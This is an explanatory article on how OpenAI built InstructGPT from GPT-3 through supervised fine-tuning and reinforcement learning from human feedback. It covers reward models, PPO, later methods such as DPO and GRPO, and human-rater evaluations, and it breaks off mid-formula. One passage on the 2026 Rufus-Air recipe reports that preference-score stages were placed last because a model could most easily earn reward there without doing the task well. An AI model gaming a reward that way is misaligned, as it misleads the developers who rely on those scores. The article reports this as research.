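# InstructGPT and how instruction tuning made language models usable in business products

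## What using a language model took before instruction tuning

InstructGPT is a family of language models that the AI company OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's outputs, so that it would carry out requests written in ordinary English. Customers could try early versions from January 2021, and a year later InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's paid service. Further training on a wide mix of requests, so that a model can handle new ones, is called instruction tuning, and it is now a standard stage in building a commercial language model. Companies also built products on the original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 without instruction tuning. The data, skill and money those products required are the baseline for judging what InstructGPT changed.

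### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "wasn't" almost zero. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. To write text, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

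The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI presented it. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and shifts the parameters so as to reduce the quantity

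$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This stage is pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model.

People use a base model by writing a prompt, which is the text the model continues. One of Jurafsky and Martin's prompts starts with "Q", asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and ends with "A:". The web has many question-and-answer pages, so "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable one after that. The output answers the question, although the model was trained only to predict how text continues.

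### A request as a piece of web text

A language model without instruction tuning fails to answer a request when the most likely continuation is something other than a reply. OpenAI's 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's output, which the news site The Decoder reprinted, was four more requests to explain something to a six-year-old, covering the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered with a sentence about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back to earth.

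Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, attributed the failure in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to GPT-3 guessing at a pattern as though the prompt were "text on a random webpage". On the web, such a sentence might appear in a list of exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give a similar example. The prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the output was an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road.

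*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributes the trouble to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The formula above supports this, since no term in it depends on what a user wanted.

OpenAI picked this example for a launch, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed like this. GPT-3 could do a fair amount when given a request with no examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 71.2% with solved questions included (few-shot). The model therefore held a good deal of knowledge, but how much of it users got depended on how they wrote the prompt. This was a nuisance for paying customers.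 Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, a Fortune newsletter, reported that it could be very difficult to make GPT-3 write what a user had in mind.

### Three routes to a working product

In 2020 or 2021, a company that wanted software to sort customer complaints by topic could use an established method. Staff or contractors labelled past complaints by topic, and engineers trained a model to reproduce the labels. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as the dominant approach in the field until 2019. The engineers could start from a pretrained model such as Google's BERT and fine-tune it, which meant continuing its training on the smaller set of labelled complaints.

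Brown and colleagues reported that each task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Labelling 10,000 examples at one minute each would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly a month of work, before training could begin. A second task, such as drafting replies to complaints, required a second dataset. A company also needed people who could train, test and host a model.

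Fine-tuning a model on a labelled dataset gave strong accuracy, often the best then available on benchmarks. But Brown and colleagues warned that training on a narrow dataset can make a model depend on accidental patterns in the data, so that its test score overstates how well it will do on new inputs. They also noted that large labelled datasets are hard to collect for some tasks, such as critiquing a short story.

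With GPT-3, customers could avoid most of the labelling. OpenAI sold access to the model through an API, which let a customer's software send text over the internet and get the model's continuation back. The customer wrote a few-shot prompt, which contained some solved cases in a consistent layout, followed by the new case with the answer left blank. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so typically 10 to 100 examples would fit. The examples changed which continuation was probable but left the model's parameters unchanged.

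Using GPT-3 well meant writing a document whose natural next line was the output the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues print mock-ups of the prompts that GPT-3 users sent. One, for summarising, begins by saying that the writer's second grader asked what a passage means, then gives the passage and breaks off just before the writer's plain-language version. A mock-up of an InstructGPT prompt does the same job with one line, "Summarize this for a second-grade student". Such instructions were uncommon enough among GPT-3 prompts that OpenAI had contractors write some before it could train the first InstructGPT.

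Experts had to search for good prompts too. To give GPT-3 a better chance in their comparisons, two of the InstructGPT authors competed for an hour each to find the best text to put before a user's request. They chose the winner with a scoring model trained on human rankings. A start-up would have had no such model, and presumably judged the outputs by eye or put together test cases by hand.

Using a language model did not require machine-learning engineers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), many developers on the company's platform had no traditional background in AI or software engineering. Abran Maldonado of Create Labs, who worked with first-time developers, said in the same article that those who did best with GPT-3 were great communicators.

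Prompting cost little up front, but OpenAI charged by the token, so customers paid for the worked examples again with every request. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gave the price in early 2022 as $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on the model's speed and capability. At the top rate, a 2,000-token prompt cost 12 cents each time, while a 50-token instruction cost 0.3 cents.

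With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 sometimes matched fine-tuned models. On TriviaQA, it equalled or beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. But Brown and colleagues found it weak on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on the reading-comprehension datasets RACE and QuAC.

A company could also fine-tune GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish the model's parameters, so customers had to do this through the API. OpenAI announced the option for developers only on 14 December 2021, in *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021). The customer supplied a file of examples and ran a single command, so most of the skill went into choosing and cleaning the examples. OpenAI reported that one customer had raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%, and that another, which added fresh data from its product every week, had halved its error rate.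 OpenAI selected these successes for a product announcement, so they show what fine-tuning could do in good cases but not the typical gain.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 probably required much less data than starting from a smaller model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a current guide to newer models, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3* reported that OpenAI charged a premium for fine-tuned models, which customers could partly recover because their prompts needed fewer examples. Needs also changed after training. Koko, a peer-support service for mental health, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to reflect a rise in eating disorders during the pandemic. Each fine-tuned model was made for one company's job, and a different job required another file of examples.

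The newer options did not immediately replace task-specific fine-tuning. It was still common around the time of GPT-3's release, according to Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a textbook chapter on the period.

### GPT-3 as a business in March 2021

On 25 March 2021, nine months after the API opened, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the API. Viable summarized customer complaints from surveys, help-desk tickets and chat logs. Fable Studio generated dialogue for the heroine of an interactive story. Algolia sold a search tool that took readers to the part of a document that answered their question. After tests on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia reported precision of at least 91% and said the tool answered complex questions accurately four times as often as BERT.

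These figures come from a company promoting its product, and the announcement includes no revenue figure and no breakdown by customer. 4.5 billion words a day is an average of 15 million for each of 300 applications, but there were very likely a few heavy users and many small ones. Some of the March traffic may have come from an early InstructGPT, trained only on written answers, which had been on the API in beta since January 2021. But most of the nine months fell before January, and the announcement mentions only GPT-3.

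OpenAI spared customers some of the prompt writing. It supplied a library of starter prompts for dozens of uses, and its classification service searched a customer's labelled examples for those closest to each new input and inserted them into the prompt. Customers also had to submit every application for OpenAI's review before launch and add safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or a person checking the outputs.

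Several hundred companies had already built and sold products on base models. The question about InstructGPT is therefore how much of the prompt writing, data collection and checking it removed, and for which kinds of work.

### What sets instruction tuning apart

Prompting changes a model's input but not its parameters. Task-specific fine-tuning changes the parameters, using examples of one task to improve results on that task. Instruction tuning also changes the parameters, but it uses examples of many tasks written as requests, and it succeeds if the model then handles kinds of requests that were not in the training data. It also shifts the training work to the model's maker, which does it once for all customers.

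OpenAI suggested that one way to think about instruction tuning is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that prompt writers struggled to bring out. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI reasoned that this left limited room for teaching new capabilities. If that is right, instruction tuning mostly replaces the work of the prompt writer, and a task that GPT-3 could not do under any prompt should stay hard afterwards.

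Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method of instruction tuning. It uses people's rankings of outputs to train a model towards the outputs they prefer. Another method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce answers that people wrote, using the same next-token objective as pretraining but on different text. InstructGPT was trained with both. FLAN and T0, two instruction-tuned models from 2021, used only supervised fine-tuning, on public datasets to which their makers had added written instructions. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and only later applied it to following instructions.

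Jurafsky and Martin use "instruction tuning" only for the supervised stage and class RLHF as "preference alignment". The broader sense of the term, which covers both, suits InstructGPT better because OpenAI used the two stages in sequence to produce a single model that carries out requests.

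## How InstructGPT was trained

Three earlier projects developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that used most of the compute in InstructGPT's training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which behaviour was better. They trained one neural network to predict the contractors' choices, and another, which controlled the robot or played the game, learned to earn high scores from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labelers preferred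 the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used the same procedure but applied it to the range of tasks customers requested instead of summarization. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers wrote, trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. It trained models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

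### Prompts and labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. In earlier work with less contact, Ziegler and colleagues sent their comparisons to Scale AI with written instructions and about 100 examples, and the summarising models they trained mostly copied whole sentences from the input. They suspected this was partly because some labelers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, and the InstructGPT team also ran a chat room.

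GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain instructions, so the labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, which OpenAI asked the labelers to keep varied. Others were based on uses that companies had described when they applied for access to the API. For a third kind, a labeler wrote an instruction and several solved cases, such as an instruction to identify the sentiment of a tweet and several correctly labeled tweets. OpenAI turned each of these sets into several training examples by holding back one answer at a time and leaving the other solved cases in the prompt.

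OpenAI trained the beta version of InstructGPT on this material, then collected prompts from the customers who used it. It took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and not from customers' live products. A notice in the Playground warned users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI also dropped near-duplicates that began with the same long stretch of text, capped each organisation at roughly 200 prompts, and filtered the training data to remove prompts containing personal information. It put all of an organisation's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so a good test result could not come from training on the same customer's prompts.

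The prompts went into separate datasets for the three steps:

| Step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote nearly nine in ten of the 12,725 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. Many of these repeated the same instruction with different worked examples, so the number of distinct tasks was well below 12,725. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers'. Including those OpenAI held back for validation, the answers total about 620,000 tokens, or 470,000 words.

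The dataset of answers that OpenAI's labelers wrote was small for a general-purpose model. It contained about as many answers as a company might have needed for one task-specific model, but covered many kinds of request.

Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers sort the customers' prompts in the reward-model dataset by use. The examples in this table paraphrase prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble real ones.

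| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a customer-service chat, including any complaints |
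| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | A fragment with no clear request |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

Generation and brainstorming account for 57% of the prompts. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets because software can mark the answers, account for about 18%. A story about a bear has no answer key, which is a large part of why OpenAI needed people to judge the outputs. People typed these prompts into a page for trying out models, so the mix in finished business products may have been different. At least 96% of the data was in English.

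Labelers had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted and skip the prompt if they could not tell. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and avoiding harm. For its final evaluations, it put truthfulness and avoiding harm first.

### Supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI continued GPT-3's training on the labelers' prompts and answers, with the same loss as in pretraining. After one pass through the dataset, the loss on validation examples, which are kept out of training, began to rise. Engineers normally take this as a sign to stop, because the model is overfitting, or learning the particular training examples at the expense of new ones. OpenAI made 16 passes because further training kept improving the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the outputs. It chose the final version by reward-model score, which predicted people's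 preferences better than validation loss did.

Ouyang and colleagues report this result without explaining it. A likely reason is that validation loss depends on the probability of one labeler's exact words, so a model can have a poor loss and still write good answers in different words. Stiennon and colleagues had described a related weakness of supervised training. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the bad ones.

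Written examples are also limited because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. A labeler who can't write a good rap lyric, for example, may still be able to pick the better of two. Christiano and colleagues had this limit in mind when they turned to comparisons.

OpenAI calls the model trained for 16 passes SFT and used it as a baseline in its tests. Reinforcement learning started from a different model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' answers for only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining text, because it found that this helped the later training.

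### The reward model

For each prompt in the second dataset, a labeler saw four to nine outputs. The labeler scored each one from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. The reward model learned from the rankings. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

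Ranking also saves labelers time, because a ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. After reading a prompt once, a labeler can produce 6 pairs by ranking four outputs or 36 by ranking nine. The 33,207 prompts could yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI discarded ties. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, so it is usually unknown whether a second labeler would have agreed.

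The reward model is itself a language model of the GPT-3 type, with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model that layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the reward model it outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$. For each prompt with $K$ ranked outputs, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

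Here $r_w$ is the score of the answer the labeler preferred, and $r_l$ is the score of the other answer in the pair. The sum runs over all the pairs from the prompt, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability.

As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring answer. If the labeler did choose it, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, and training moves the two scores further apart. If the labeler chose the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction much more strongly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the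 gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that an output scored above the average for those answers.

At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs of ranked answers into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. An answer ranked against eight others appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect trained on it eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. This also took less computation, because nine answers then need nine runs of the reward model instead of 36.

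OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all three sizes of InstructGPT. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to final models that were just as strong.

### Reinforcement learning

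In the last step, the model trains on its own answers. The training software picks a customer's prompt at random, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Some prompts contain chat transcripts, but the model never has to respond to a user's reply to its own answer.

OpenAI ran about 256,000 episodes on 31,144 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt. The reward model scored every answer, and no person read them. This saved human effort because people judged outputs for 33,207 prompts, and the reward model extended those judgements to a much larger number of new answers. Christiano and colleagues had designed their system for the same purpose, and their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing programs did.

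OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round the model answered 512 prompts, so the 256,000 episodes amounted to about 500 rounds. Another network with 6 billion parameters, the value function, estimated how much reward to expect. PPO then raised the probability of the tokens in answers that did better than the estimate and lowered it for answers that did worse. To limit the size of each step, PPO gave no additional gain for moving a token's probability more than 20% from its level at the start of the round.

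The full quantity that training maximises is

$$\underset{\text{episodes}}{\text{average}}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,d(x,y)\big]+\gamma\;\underset{\text{passages}}{\text{average}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],\qquad d(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model that $\pi$ started from. Each gives a whole answer a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reward $r(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose parameters are now fixed. A passage of pretraining text is written $z$.

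The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give answers that the supervised model was unlikely to give. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02.

If the logarithm of the probability ratio is 15 for the earlier answer with a reward of 1.2, the penalty is 0.02 × 15, or 0.3, which leaves 0.9. The ratio itself is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, but if the answer is 100 tokens long, each token is on average only 16% more probable than it was before reinforcement learning. A second answer with a lower reward of 1.0 and a log-ratio of 2 would score 0.96 after its penalty, slightly better than the first.

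The log-ratio can be negative for a single answer, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. But its average over the model's own answers cannot be negative, so on average the penalty always lowers the reward when the model moves away from its starting point.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, since the model might otherwise settle on one kind that scores well. It also keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because scores for very different text may be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues, who rewarded a model for continuing stories in a positive tone, relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

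The term with $\gamma$ is the log-probability of passages from GPT-3's original training data, so maximising it is the same as minimising the pretraining loss. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks. It used eight pretraining passages for every episode and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. This value cannot be compared with the 0.02 for the KL penalty, because the two multiply quantities on different scales. Ouyang and colleagues call models trained with $\gamma$ at zero "PPO" and models trained with the pretraining text mixed in "PPO-ptx". Unless they say otherwise, "InstructGPT" in their paper means PPO-ptx.

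A developer can repeat the last two steps by collecting rankings of the newest model's outputs, training a new reward model on them and running reinforcement learning again. Ziegler and colleagues found evidence that gathering new comparisons during training helps with some tasks. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a model trained on one initial batch. It made little difference for matching a writing style. OpenAI repeated the steps only to a limited extent for InstructGPT, and most of the ranked outputs came from supervised models.

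### Compute

AI developers often measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 24 hours. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
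| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, because the model had to generate each answer before being trained on it, the reward model and value function also had to process the answers, and the pretraining mix added about two million passages.

The figures cover single training runs and exclude failed and experimental runs and the labelers' pay. OpenAI published no amount for either exclusion, although it described the total as a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. Even if the true total was several times higher, a company that already had a large pretrained model, which was the expensive part, could easily afford to make it follow instructions.

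### How the recipe has changed by 2026

Developers still start with supervised fine-tuning and use reinforcement learning, but they have changed nearly everything else. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to long sequences of stages, each with its own data and kind of feedback.

Some of the changes make the training simpler. PPO as OpenAI used it needs four large networks at once: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model, the value function and the reinforcement learning. They started from the objective above without its pretraining part. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises it has a known form,

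$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is again the frozen starting model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\,d(x,y)$, with $d$ the same log-ratio as before, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting the result into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the language model itself:

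$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{average}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta d_w-\beta d_l)\big].$$

Here $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $d_w$ is 5 and $d_l$ is −3, the scaled difference is again 0.8 and the loss is again 0.37. Training lowers the loss by making preferred answers more probable, relative to the starting model, than rejected ones. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single messages. In its basic form, the method uses a fixed set of answers, so the model gets no feedback on the new answers it would write as it changes.

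Developers who kept reinforcement learning have simplified it as well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work favours methods without a value function, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training software compares each answer's reward with the others'.

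Feedback now also comes from sources other than human labellers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes training an assistant, without human labels about harm, to avoid harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles, and an AI model used it to judge the answers. To change the assistant's behaviour, developers can edit the list instead of paying for a new round of labelling.

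Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming by comparing them with a known solution or running the code on a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls training on such automatically checked rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This approach would not have worked for most of InstructGPT's prompts, since a program cannot check whether a short story is good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that developers have turned to rubrics for open-ended work, which break quality down into explicit criteria. An AI model marks the answer on each criterion and the marks are added up to give the reward, so the result depends heavily on how good the marking is.

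In September 2026, Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues published *Rufus-Air*, a recipe that combines most of these methods. They started from an open base model with 106 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 9.01 million examples, about 700 times as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They commissioned no new human labelling. All the examples came from public datasets, and other AI models had written many of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning used 512 processors for about 13 days and was the largest expense the team could account for, whereas for InstructGPT it had been by far the cheaper part.

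Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, for reasoning, coding, following instructions and three kinds of agent work. RLHF was the last of the eight stages. Chang and colleagues ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could earn reward without doing the task well, and they put preference scores at the end because they considered those the easiest to exploit. For RLHF, they used GRPO, an existing open reward model and 75,815 prompts from a public dataset. This stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another AI model.

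Some leading companies still pay people to compare model outputs. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says its crowd workers choose between outputs, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing.

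## What human raters preferred

OpenAI's main evidence for InstructGPT is an experiment in which people compared its outputs with GPT-3's. The test set contained 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers, none of whom had supplied training data. Labelers judged the outputs with scores, yes-or-no questions and rankings, as they had when producing training data for the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues report win rates, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred one model's output to another's. They compared every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on answers written by labelers. They chose it because it performed near the middle of the range. GPT-3 did worst. A few-shot prompt raised it to about the level of GPT-3 versions fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, but it still fell short of SFT. InstructGPT beat SFT 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

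In direct comparisons of the largest models, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3) and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4). The 71% figure better reflects what a business gained, since GPT-3's customers rarely sent it requests without any such prompting. Even that comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because the researchers put the same few-shot text in front of every request, whether it asked for a story or a summary. A company with one task could write examples of that task.

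Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For this mix of requests, their preferences depended more on training with human feedback than on a hundredfold difference in size. One likely reason is that GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. For example, it responded to the request about the moon landing by writing more requests.

Labelers' answers to the yes-or-no questions show more clearly what they liked. InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, wrote something suitable for a customer assistant, and followed explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. About a quarter of the prompts used to train the reward model contained such a constraint. Sexual content, violent content and harmful advice were too rare for the researchers to detect a difference.

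Labelers also looked for made-up content in closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only the text supplied, as in summarising an article. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Both rates combine three model sizes, not just the largest. Labelers could check answers against the source text, which is easier than checking claims about the world. A company that published InstructGPT's summaries without reading them would still have published made-up content about one time in five.

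### Other prompts and other labelers

The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. One of their made-up examples of these is a numbered list of baby names that stops after "Theo" for the model to continue. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT by similar margins, although its larger versions did slightly worse than on the original prompts. Since customers had worded these prompts to suit GPT-3, InstructGPT's lead cannot have come only from its handling of plain instructions.

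A model trained on the judgements of about 40 people might have learned their quirks. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. OpenAI had chosen the training labelers partly for ranking outputs as the researchers did, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. The second group had not taken the screening test, so they had not been selected for that agreement.

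The researchers ran a similar test on the reward model. They divided the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of left-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so most of what the reward models had learned carried over to other labelers.

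Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and labelers in the second group 77.3%. The reward model was about as good as another labeler at predicting a labeler's choice. Disagreement on about a quarter of comparisons makes any single ranking unreliable, but it doesn't explain InstructGPT's lead. Random disagreement pushes win rates towards 50%, so a win rate of 85% means labelers could usually see the difference.

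All these labelers came through the same two companies and did the same kind of paid work. The checks show that other contractors shared the training labelers' preferences, but not that customers did.

### Labelers were not the users

Labelers marked the customer's intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts, and they couldn't see what the output was for. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. A labeler can tell whether the advertisement is fluent and describes the product, but the customer knows whether it suits the brand and can find out whether it sells anything.

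OpenAI generally told labelers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The win rates are therefore least informative about specialised work, such as drafting a contract, where a plausible-looking mistake could be expensive. Only one person judged most comparisons, so it is impossible to tell the prompts on which nearly everyone would prefer InstructGPT from those on which people would disagree.

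In the final evaluation, labelers were also told to put truthfulness and avoiding harm ahead of helpfulness, the reverse of the priorities used in training. They could still favor an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

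This change probably made the test harder for InstructGPT, which had been trained to meet a somewhat different standard. The 85% figure also doesn't estimate how often customers would have chosen InstructGPT, because a customer who wants a persuasive advertisement may rank two drafts differently from a labeler told to put truth first.

The models in the experiment were not necessarily the ones customers used. According to an online post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two InstructGPT models on its API, with a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback. The win rates are good evidence that the approach works, but they do not measure the performance of those two models.

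### Whose preferences the models learned

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the labelers who did not reply may have differed from those who did.

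OpenAI's researchers also influenced the training by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases. Customers supplied the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they trained the model to match the preferences of a specific group of people rather than "human values" in general.

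Some of InstructGPT's habits may come from the instructions given to its labelers. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that no one could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for the influence of particular groups in the opinions that models express. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the score is

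$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

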